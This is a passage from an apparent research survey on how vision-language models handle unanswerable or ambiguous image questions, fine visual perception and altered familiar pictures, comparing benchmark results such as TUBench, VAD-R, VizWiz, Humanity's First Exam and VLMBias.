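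| Documents | The document can't support the inference, as with a question about a future year | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | A note contradicts the document | 85 | 37.6% |

Their explanation is that models decline to answer when the gap is obvious from the input and otherwise try to work around it. A model can often tell that a rewritten question is broken just by reading it, and an almost black image is clearly unreadable. But a masked image still contains visible fragments, and its question makes sense, so the model tries to infer the answer from what is left.

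Another possible explanation for the low figure on masked images is that Claude could make a reasonable guess from the text even when it couldn't see the relevant part of the picture. Masking leaves the question and its answer options intact, and the Mirage study found that models can answer many questions of this type from the text alone. Rewriting the question removes some of the clues in the text. But this doesn't explain why Claude declined more often when the image was blurred or dark, since those edits also leave the text intact. That difference is 17 percentage points, or about two standard errors, so it could be partly due to chance.

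Missing text isn't always easy to notice either. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBench*, took geometry problems, deleted one necessary condition from the wording and made sure that the diagram didn't supply it. The shortened problem still reads like a normal one. He and colleagues then compared models using two standard measures. Precision is the share of the questions a model called unanswerable that really were, and recall is the share of the unanswerable questions that it identified. The F1 score combines them:

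F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had an F1 score of 76.8% on photographs but only 19.5% on the geometry problems. A model that called every question unanswerable would have scored 66.7% on both. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) later reported that a newer model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, did no better on geometry, scoring 10.1%. The geometry problems are hard even when complete, and a model may have to work through most of the solution before it discovers that a condition is missing.

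On TUBench's photographs, GPT-4o similarly recognized obvious gaps more often than subtle ones. It recognized 87.1% of the unanswerable questions when the photograph gave no information about what was asked, such as whether a ribbon-cutting ceremony was for a new school. When part of the relevant object was outside the frame, it recognized only 36.2%. One such question is whether a building has fewer than five floors, when the photograph cuts it off after the third. The visible floors seem to prompt the model to answer, as do the visible fragments of a masked diagram.

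### Whether edited images give the answer away

Editing an image can leave traces. If a benchmark blanks out table cells only to make questions unanswerable, a model could learn to decline whenever it sees a blank cell, without reading the question.

He and Chen looked for such shortcuts in three older benchmarks. They trained a small classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable, giving the model only the image or only the text:

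- **TUBench:** From the image alone, the classifier identified the blanked tables with 99.67% accuracy.
- **MM-UPD:** *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced this benchmark of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option is missing (820 questions), the options don't fit the question (919) or the image doesn't fit it (356). When the correct option was missing, the classifier could tell from the text alone with 99.84% accuracy.
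- **UNK-VQA:** *UNK-VQA* (2023) made about 10,000 questions by editing images or wording in five ways, such as masking an object or leaving out a detail. Here the classifier did no better overall than always guessing the more common label.

The UNK-VQA result shows that edits don't have to leave an obvious trace. Even when they do, models don't necessarily use it. He and colleagues had already tested this for their tables by blanking cells that had nothing to do with the question. The models did about as well as on the original tables, so they weren't treating every blank cell as a reason to decline. MM-AQA probably has the same weakness, since masks and heavy blur appear only in its unanswerable questions, but Claude evidently didn't exploit it, because it still answered about three quarters of the questions with masked images. The shortcut matters more for training, where a model that sees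 thousands of blanked tables could easily learn to decline whenever a cell is blank.

To avoid the problem, He and Chen built VAD-R from unedited photographs. A language model wrote candidate questions, and a classifier that saw only the text removed those whose answerability it could predict. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked the remaining 4,066 unanswerable candidates against the photographs and kept 926. An equal number of answerable questions brought the benchmark to 1,852. On the 300 test questions, new classifiers that saw only the text or only the image did no better than chance. A person who checked 100 of the test questions found 93 of the labels and explanations correct.

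The most common reasons a VAD-R question is unanswerable are that the relevant detail is too small or unclear (52.4%) and that something hides it (44.3%). A question can have more than one reason. The first reason is close to visual challenge, because whether a detail is too small depends on the model's vision. A model with better vision than Qwen3.6-27B might read a distant sign correctly and lose a point for answering.

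He and Chen gave 11 models the VAD-R questions without any hint that some were unanswerable. The eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed ones declined 16.3%. The 11 range from LLaVA-v1.5, an early open model that declined almost none, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is newer than the models in MM-AQA but still declined only 22.5%. When He and Chen instead asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, the models correctly said no for 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable questions. (The models' internal activity also separated the two kinds of question fairly well.)

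When asked directly whether questions were answerable, however, the closed models accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones, though they had attempted 98.0% of them when they simply had to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted just 38.4%. Part of the improvement on unanswerable questions therefore came from greater general caution, as with the cautious prompt in HumbleBench.

### Questions from blind people

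People also ask unanswerable questions without meaning to. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes *VizWiz*, the oldest of these datasets, which contains 31,173 questions that blind people asked aloud about photographs they had taken with their phones. Ten crowdworkers answered each question. They could mark the photograph as unsuitable, for example because it was too blurry, or mark the question as unanswerable from the photograph. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the crowdworkers gave one of these two responses.

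The examples show why a confident guess could be harmful. One person asked what type of pills they were holding, but the photograph was too poor to tell. Others asked when a product would expire or what temperature an oven was set to, but the photographs didn't show the answer. A sighted person would normally notice the problem and take another picture, but these users couldn't see it and depended on the system to point it out.

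VizWiz also shows that some apparent shortcuts rely on legitimate evidence. Gurari and colleagues trained a program to predict from the photograph alone whether the question was unanswerable. It reached an average precision of 64 out of 100, compared with 71.7 for a program that also had the question and roughly 30 for random guessing. Nobody had edited these photographs to make the questions unanswerable. Blur and bad framing are real signs that a photograph won't answer a question, and a useful assistant should take them into account. A test like VAD-R, which filters out easy cues, can show whether a model compares the question with the image, but it may understate how well the model would do with photographs like these.

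### Hidden objects in simulated rooms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, had more control over the missing evidence because they worked with computer-generated rooms. They placed one object in front of another and measured how much of the second object remained visible. Then they asked about its position, distance or size, with "Cannot determine" as one of the options. If less than 5% of the object was visible, that was the correct choice for these questions. The table shows how five of the eight models used this option:

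| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% |

No model exceeded 55% on both recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined) and precision (the share of the questions it declined that were unanswerable). GPT-4o declined most of the unanswerable questions, but more than half of the questions it declined were answerable. GPT-5-mini was right more often when it declined, but it missed over 90% of the unanswerable questions. The models weren't declining at random, because only 22.0% of the questions were unanswerable and every model's precision was well above that.

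The models did well on questions about whether the object was visible, so poor perception can't easily explain these results. Many of them apparently noticed that an object had disappeared behind a cabinet and still answered a question about its size. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check the visible evidence before answering raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

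### Vague questions and requests for more information

Sometimes the image has all the necessary evidence, but the user hasn't said what they want to know. If someone sends the kitchen photograph and asks "How many are there?", they could mean the mugs or the hooks, so the best reply may be to ask which.

One of the ambiguous questions in MM-AQA is an engineering problem about a concrete foundation. The rewritten text says that engineers may measure a critical boundary at either of two distances from the column, which give different results, and doesn't say which one to use. The model is supposed to decline to answer. But it could instead calculate both results and explain which convention each one follows, which would be grounded and more useful than "I don't know." MM-AQA would probably count this as a failure, because it detects abstention by searching for a fixed set of phrases. A reply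 asking the user which convention to use could fail for the same reason.

None of the benchmarks in this section measures how often models ask for clarification, and several have formats that prevent it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, required models to reply with a single letter. In ISEval, models seldom pointed out an unclear reference unless prompted to check the question, which is some indirect evidence that they rarely ask for clarification.

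A vaguely worded question can still be answerable if the image makes its meaning clear. The most common question in VizWiz was "What is this?", which is easy to interpret when the photograph shows a single squash. Some users also added details to avoid confusion. One asked which of two bags would be suitable for a gift, then specified, "The small one or the tall one?"

In a related study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models recognize when another picture would help. They showed models two objects of the same type from an angle that distorted their relative sizes, and asked which was larger. A model succeeded if it answered correctly, or if it declined to answer and then picked the most informative of five other views. GPT-5.4 picked the best view 70.9% of the time when that was its only task. When it first had to decide whether to answer, it succeeded 28.5% of the time, slightly below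 the 30% expected from random choices.

The published figures suggest that GPT-5.4 rarely declined to answer when it needed another view, though it usually picked the right view once it had declined. It answered correctly in 15.6% of cases and declined in 16.7%. Its remaining successes made up 12.9% of all cases, so it picked the right view about three quarters of the time after declining. These figures need some caution, because two of the open models have two-step scores below their rates of correct answers alone, which shouldn't be possible under the study's definition.

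## Humanity's First Exam and other tests of fine perception

The question about the mugs under the shelf has a true premise, and the photograph contains everything needed to answer it. A model that answers "six" has therefore lost or misused information in the image. Questions like this were the weakest category for closed models in HaloQuest, and several research groups have since built benchmarks from visual tasks that people find easy. Their results look contradictory, because the best model scored 10.6% on one benchmark and 97.8% on another.

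### How detail gets lost

The simplest cause is resolution. Suppose the kitchen photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, each mug is 400 pixels wide, and only a 40-pixel sliver of the half-hidden mug is visible. If the system shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels wide, a whole mug becomes about 22 pixels wide and the sliver about two. At that size the sliver may blend into its neighbor, and no later step can recover it. Many current models keep more pixels by accepting larger images or cutting them into tiles, but this gives the language model a longer sequence to process.

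In an experiment on resolution in *HumanVQA*, reducing the number of image vectors that Qwen2.5-7B received from 1,280 to 16 lowered its accuracy on two-option questions from 88% to 76%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model kept about two thirds of its lead over chance with just over 1% of the vectors. Most of those questions evidently don't depend on fine detail, unlike a question about a half-hidden mug.

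An image can be cut into patches without losing any information. A color patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 768 numbers, three for each pixel, and encoders often use vectors at least that long. Whether detail is lost depends more on which properties of the patch the encoder has learned to keep than on the cutting itself.

Many encoders learn this from captions. In contrastive training, a common method, the encoder learns to give each image a vector close to that of its caption and far from those of other captions. If the caption is "mugs hanging under a shelf," the encoder can match it to the photograph without recording whether there are six mugs or seven.

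Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, found that matching images to text can make an encoder worse at separating similar categories when the text is less specific than the categories. They also found that contrastive training preserved the differences between similar categories better than training to generate text or reconstruct images. The problem therefore seems to be vague captions rather than captions in general.

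Finally, the language model has to use what the vectors contain. Even if they record the rim of the seventh mug, the model has to find that rim among hundreds of vectors, distinguish it from the rims next to it and turn the result into a number.

### Where the loss occurs

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much gets lost at each step by comparing three ways of identifying closely related categories, such as different models of aircraft. The first column below gives the accuracy of specialist vision systems. The second is for linear classifiers, simple programs that sort images using only the vectors from a vision-language model's encoder. The third is for vision-language models that answered in words after extra training on the same datasets.

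| Subject | Specialist system | Classifier using image vectors | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93.1% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Dogs | 97.3% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Cars | 97.1% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Food | 98.6% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| Aircraft | 95.4% | 78.9% | 66.2% |

The specialist systems show how much detail can be recovered from the photographs. For aircraft, accuracy drops by 16.5 points from the specialist to the classifier, and by another 12.7 points from the classifier to the answer in words. For birds, the same drops are about 1.5 and about 6 points. Detail can therefore be lost at either step, and the share lost at each depends on the subject.

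These figures are a rough guide. A linear classifier can only use differences that the vectors represent in a simple way, so some of the first drop may come from information that is present but harder to extract. The last two columns may also combine results from different models.

The second drop can be much larger for specialized images. On one set of remote-sensing images, a classifier using the vectors from Qwen3-VL was right 96.0% of the time, while the model itself got only 62.9% of true-or-false questions right. The classifier did better even though it had the harder task of choosing among all the categories. But it had learned from labeled examples of those categories, and Yu and colleagues think the model had rarely encountered the category names in training. If so, the model lacked knowledge, which can't explain a miscount of mugs.

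Yu and colleagues report the opposite pattern for ordinary photographs of aircraft. Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a classifier using its vectors reached only 62.1%. These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the vectors are the weak point here, because choosing from a few options is much easier than choosing from every aircraft in the dataset.

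In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the failure to the step from vectors to words. Their benchmark has 388 questions like those in children's textbooks and tests of visual development, such as finding a missing puzzle piece or following a line through a tangle. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. On a 20-question version, it beat the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

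In one example from Chen and colleagues, Gemini had to find the piece that fits a gap. It described one candidate as having a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck," then chose the wrong one. A person would compare the outlines directly. Chen and colleagues argue that the model turns continuous shapes into words, which are too coarse to preserve small differences in outline.

This is plausible, but the model's written reasoning can't establish it. The description may be vague because the vectors were already vague. Chen and colleagues also tested three image generators on 280 of the tasks, asking them to draw the solution on the picture instead of describing it in words. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none of them solved any mazes. These were different systems, and Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the scores directly, but it's clear that drawing the answer didn't remove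 the difficulty.

### What Humanity's First Exam measures

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) drew early attention to such failures with a set of questions called BlindTest. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) say these questions are so simple that a sighted person never misses them. By late 2026 the best models answered most simple visual questions correctly, so a group at Google tested whether they do so every time.

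*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, 316 of them with images. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three of them got it right. People answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time.

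Eighteen models answered every question six times. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time, all groups | Right every time, vision groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

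"Right every time" means that the model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. This is 1 for six correct answers, 5/15 (33%) for five, 1/15 (7%) for four and zero for fewer. The score for the group is the product of the four results. A single mistake in a group's 24 tries therefore leaves single-try accuracy at 96% but cuts the score for consistency to 33%.

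Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly all of them solved every group at least once. But a model could meet that standard by getting one of a group's four questions right once in 16 tries. The results for individual questions are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.8% of them on a single try and 97.9% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so when it failed a question, it nearly always failed it repeatedly.

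If a detail never reaches the language model, we should expect the model to fail repeatedly, because the image normally produces the same vectors on every try and randomness enters when the model chooses its words. A model could also fail repeatedly by misreading good vectors in the same way each time. If a model sometimes succeeds, at least some of the information probably got through, unless the model made a lucky guess. On average, the models had about as many questions they never got right as questions they got right only some of the time.

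Some of the difficulty also comes from particular pictures. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in only 11 of 324 tries combined. All four variants tested the same skill, so something about that one must have made it much harder.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Both judges were among the models being tested, and people only spot-checked the labels. The 73% figure is also high partly because most of the questions have images and the best models have almost mastered the text-only ones.

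Perception causes errors even in tests meant to exclude it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rejected questions that required only sharp vision and kept those about what a scene implies, such as why someone stopped chasing a bus. They still attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception, though their definition of perception includes judgments such as whether a car would fit into a space.

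### Extra reasoning and tools

More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of groups it got right every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. Writing out the steps lets a model check its arithmetic. More reasoning might also help it find a mug it overlooked in an image, but not one that is missing from the vectors that represent the image.

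Zhang and colleagues found something similar in ActiveVision, their July 2026 benchmark. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from none to the highest multiplied the cost per question by almost 100 and increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Models did better when they could write and run image-processing code, and the best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, solved 50.6%. But code also produces errors on realistic pictures, and a model has to notice them. In one maze, an agent's code marked a shadowed hedge as part of the path, and the agent accepted the resulting route even though it went through the hedge.

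### Why the tests seem to disagree

The scores differ partly because each group chose its questions and tested people in its own way:

| Test | Choice of questions | Viewing conditions for people | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | Computer-generated scenes that are hard to summarize in words | Own pace, no help | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | 96.1% |
| HumanSightBench | Easy for people, minus those that models had mastered | Zoom allowed | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% in three tries | All three annotators had to be right |
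| Humanity's First Exam | Easy for people, and failed at least once by an earlier model | Own pace, no tools | GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.8% | 90.8% on the originals |
| *HumanVQA* | Random sample from ten older benchmarks, with two options each | Fixed image size, no zoom | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 93.5% | 81.0% |

ActiveVision has 85 questions, five for each of 17 tasks. A program places irregular shapes and curves at random, and an image generator makes the result look like a photograph. One task is to follow a rope through its crossings and list the labels along the way. Another is to count the separate areas of grassland in an aerial view. Since the shapes have no names and the positions follow no pattern, a model can't describe the scene once and then work from its description. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks.

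The models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps along a rope, so the buildup of small errors over a long task can't be the main explanation for their failures. That buildup does make long tasks harder, since a model that took each step correctly 80% of the time would finish a ten-step route only 11% of the time. The models also undercounted more as scenes became more crowded. When GPT-5.5 had to list the differences between two panels, it missed all of them at most reasoning settings because it nearly always answered that there were none.

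*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers more everyday tasks in 2,876 questions. A model solves a question if it answers correctly at least once in three tries. Counting was the hardest of the 21 abilities tested. Even by this lenient standard, GPT-6 Astra solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, and the eight models averaged 16.0%.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, gave the same model a score of 82.7% for counting. They tested six leading systems on 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision and BlindTest, and combined the results by ability:

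| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Next best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |

The choice of questions can explain much of the difference between 82.7% and 27.5%. Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so their score measures how well GPT-6 Astra counts on the questions that remain. In one of these, the model has to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same color as a marked one, and the answer is 106. Neither score measures how often the model would miscount in ordinary use.

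Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models had failed, but they used models from earlier in 2026. Sixteen of the 18 models in their results came out after they finished collecting questions, so the selection lowered the newest models' scores less than HumanSightBench's selection did.

The age of the models also matters for ActiveVision, which didn't test GPT-6 Astra. On HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.0% and GPT-6 Astra 84.0%. The benchmark seems to have only 25 of these questions, since every model's score on them is a multiple of four percentage points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.5's failure to trace ropes may therefore be weak evidence about the newest models.

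*HumanVQA* seems to show the least shared weakness among models. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they could read the question first and look for as long as they liked, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models. Individual models, including weaker ones, missed as many as 353 questions that people as a group got right.

The two-option format also hides shared failures. Suppose that none of the eleven models could see the relevant detail in a picture, and that each guessed independently. The chance that nine or more would choose the wrong option is

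[C(11, 9) + C(11, 10) + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 = 3.3%

At that rate, it would take about 60 such questions to get two that nine or more models missed. Real models often make the same mistakes, so shared failures would be easier to detect. Still, this result is weaker evidence of good perception than it first appears.

Viewing conditions also affected which questions counted as easy for people. Participants in *HumanVQA* saw images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, they scored 60.6%, although its creators had reported 98.95% for people. Questions about tiny details were therefore less likely to be among the 518, whereas annotators for HumanSightBench could zoom in to find such details. Viewing time mattered too. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question scored 66.9%, and 13 of the 20 models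 beat them. Only six models beat the people who could search at their own pace.

### Misreading or making things up

A miscount stated as fact is a hallucination under the definition used so far, but it can have very different causes. A model may merge two of the seven mugs and answer "six," which is a misperception because the answer depends on a rough reading of the image. It may also answer "six" without using the image at all, which is invention. Better vision would fix the first error but might not help with the second.

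A count that is off by one suggests that the model read the image approximately. In the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, their judge labeled 173 of 303 counting errors (57%) as near misses. The strength of this evidence depends on what the models would have guessed without the image. If the right answer is four and a model picks one of the other numbers from one to eight at random, it will be off by one 29% of the time. But if it favors common numbers such as three and five, it could be off by one nearly every time, even without the image. The second judge labeled 32% of all errors as near misses, compared with 40% for the first.

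Checking whether a model's answers change with the number of objects is more informative. Zhang and colleagues plotted the models' counts against the true counts for eight tasks. A slope of one would mean that each extra object raised the model's count by one, and a slope of zero that extra objects made no difference. All the slopes were well below one. This could happen if the models read only part of the scene, but also if they counted carefully in some cases and guessed in others.

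Repeated tries can also hint at whether a model has looked carefully. For the question with 106 rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, which can't all come from one accurate reading. Su and colleagues report that the models' reasoning on this question described counting by apparently imaginary coordinates. But consistent answers don't prove that a model has looked carefully. Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16 to the same question. In another picture, all four models shown read the made-up word "cirto" as "Grito," Spanish for "shout," on every try, which looks like an error driven by expectation. Su and colleagues present these as illustrations, not as evidence of how common each pattern is.

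A model is most clearly inventing when it confidently presents a detail that isn't in the image. Rasheed and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, working with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The edited picture showed five pins where there had been four, added more pins to a lane that should have been empty, and changed the words on a banner. The pins on the empty lane suggest that the system was filling in what a bowling alley usually contains, whereas the fifth pin alone could have been a small counting error. Because the output was an edited picture rather than an answer in words, it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would have miscounted the pins in the original.

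If a model is given no image, any visual detail it describes is invented. When Guo and colleagues removed the images, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Most of the questions it still got right had two possible answers, and it picked one and made up details to support it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and it scored 2.4% both with and without the image. The image didn't help it get more answers right, but this check can't distinguish between misreading the image and ignoring it.

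A hedged miscount, such as "I count six, but one may be hidden," is less misleading than a flat "six." According to the judge that Kelly and colleagues used, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the difference may reflect a general habit of hedging and not an ability to recognize a poor view.

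The other tests reveal less about the cause of an error. *HumanVQA* gives both options with the question, so a model that misreads the picture and one that ignores it can give the same wrong answer. The classifiers that Yu and colleagues trained can show that the vectors contain a distinction, which rules out one explanation for a wrong answer, but they can't show that the model used it.

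## Altered pictures of familiar things: telling poor sight from expectation

If a model answers that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may have counted them, or it may only have recognized a dog and recalled how many legs dogs have. Altering the picture to give the dog a fifth leg helps to separate these possibilities, because a model that counts should answer five, while one that relies on its language prior should still answer four.

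Vo, Dang and colleagues built the VLMBias benchmark on this idea in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and other familiar things, and rejected any generated image that looked poor or debatable. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

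### How five models did

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They correctly answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered pictures. The table shows their average results on six of the seven altered subjects. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Subject | What changed | Accuracy | Answers giving the expected number | Share of errors giving the expected number |
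|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% | 96% |
| Logos | A signature feature, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% | 93.0% | 99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% | 92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% | 96% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% | 56% |

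Unlike the rest, the grids are Vo and colleagues' own invention, so the expected number comes from the neighboring cells rather than from knowledge of the world.

Their overall accuracy, 17.05%, also includes optical illusions. Those were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%, and every wrong answer counted as the expected one. Without the illusions, average accuracy was 11.4%, and about 90% of errors gave the expected number. GPT-5, released later, reached 30.7% across all seven subjects. It did well on chess pieces (84.7%) but got only 4.8% of the leg questions right.

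Asking the models to look again hardly helped. When Vo and colleagues told them to double-check their answers, overall accuracy rose from 17.05% to 19.75%. When the models were told instead to set aside prior knowledge and use only what was visible, it rose to 18.92%.

Models did much better when they located each leg. Moondream-2B, a small model with a counting tool that lists the position of every item it finds, got 74.4% of the leg questions right. Molmo-72B got 48.9% right overall, and 90.1% when it pointed to the legs before answering. Both models had special training in pointing, so the difference isn't due to procedure alone, but Moondream's result shows that the extra legs were clear enough for a small model to find.

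### What a wrong number can reveal

Errors that pile up on the usual number suggest that expectation supplied the answer. Errors that scatter around the true number suggest that the model looked but saw poorly. A five-legged dog is an awkward test of this, though, because four is both the usual number and one short of the true one. A model that tries to count and overlooks a leg will also say four. Other versions of the picture can separate the explanations:

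| Legs in the picture | Model recalls the usual number | Model overlooks one leg | Model counts roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 6, 7 or 8 |

Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, so some of the wrong answers could be undercounts. Undercounting can't explain the flag results, because some flags were missing a star or stripe and the models still nearly always gave the usual number, which was too high.

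*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads and a gecko with one leg. The numbers were mostly kept small so that counting would be easy. The test has 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and an altered one, and the models chose from four numbers. People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. The 16 models, which included some from 2026, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

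The models chose the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the result, because the usual number still made up about 74% of errors when models had to supply a number without options.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues had turned reasoning off for these results. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures were altered raised the average by 4.3 points.

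The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A model that expects four legs may fill in the gap where one is missing, whereas an extra tail is visible in the picture.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with general words such as "animal," the results barely changed, so the expectation doesn't seem to come from the wording. The models apparently recognized the subject from the picture and then recalled its usual number of parts. "Language prior" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since the image triggers the expectation and the models may have learned it partly from other images.

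### When poor sight and expectation combine

A wrong answer of "four" may show where the number came from, but not why the model fell back on it. Vo and colleagues also tested people, giving some only 0.2 seconds to view each animal. This group got half of the altered pictures wrong, and 31 of their 45 wrong answers were the usual number. They had too little time to see the legs properly, so they relied on expectation. People given two seconds got 93.75% right.

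The same combination may occur in models, and removing the expectation is one way to find out. Vo and colleagues showed two models labeled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs:

| Model | Correct, no help | Usual number, no help | Correct, with examples and warning | Usual number, with examples and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
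| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 79.7% | 60.8% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 97.3% | 8.3% | 13.0% |

GPT-4.1 could often count the legs correctly once a hint suggested that the usual number might be wrong. With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but nearly four fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers. Its original errors had seemed to come only from expectation, yet correcting the expectation did not fix them. It may have been unable to count the legs, or it may have responded to the hint by guessing a different number without using the image.

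Removing the background from the pictures had a similar effect. Across all five models and seven subjects, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, while the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The drop in expected answers was therefore split about evenly between a rise in correct answers and a rise in other errors. Removing the background also changed the pictures in other ways, which could have caused some of those errors.

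Vo and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder usually records the extra leg and that the language model overrides it. Their main evidence is a classifier trained on the image vectors of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier told four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy, while the full model scored 49.7%, no better than chance.

But they also tested plain pictures of four or five rectangles, where expectation favors neither number. The classifier scored 99.4% on these and the full model only 65.5%. This model evidently made poor use of the information from its encoder even without a misleading expectation. On the animal pictures, the classifier may also have detected traces of the editing rather than the legs themselves.

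Weak counting can also go unnoticed on ordinary pictures. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because a model that can't count a spider's legs can still recall that there are eight. This problem is less likely to affect tests of fine perception that don't involve strong expectations, such as Humanity's First Exam.

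### One dog, several kinds of question

A single altered picture can serve for more than one of HaloQuest's categories. Suppose that the five-legged dog is standing in a garden with one paw off the ground:

| Question | Kind | Right response | Response of a model that assumes four legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs does the dog have? | Visual challenge | Five. | "Four." |
| Which of its four legs is raised? | False premise | It has five legs, and the front left one is raised. | "The front left one." |
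| Was the dog born with five legs? | Insufficient context | The picture can't settle that. | "The dog has four legs." |

The same mistaken belief makes all three answers wrong. HaloQuest would record the first two as failures in different categories, although a model that noticed the fifth leg might get both right. The question about the raised leg also presupposes that there are four legs, so a model could count five and still fail to challenge the "four" in the question.

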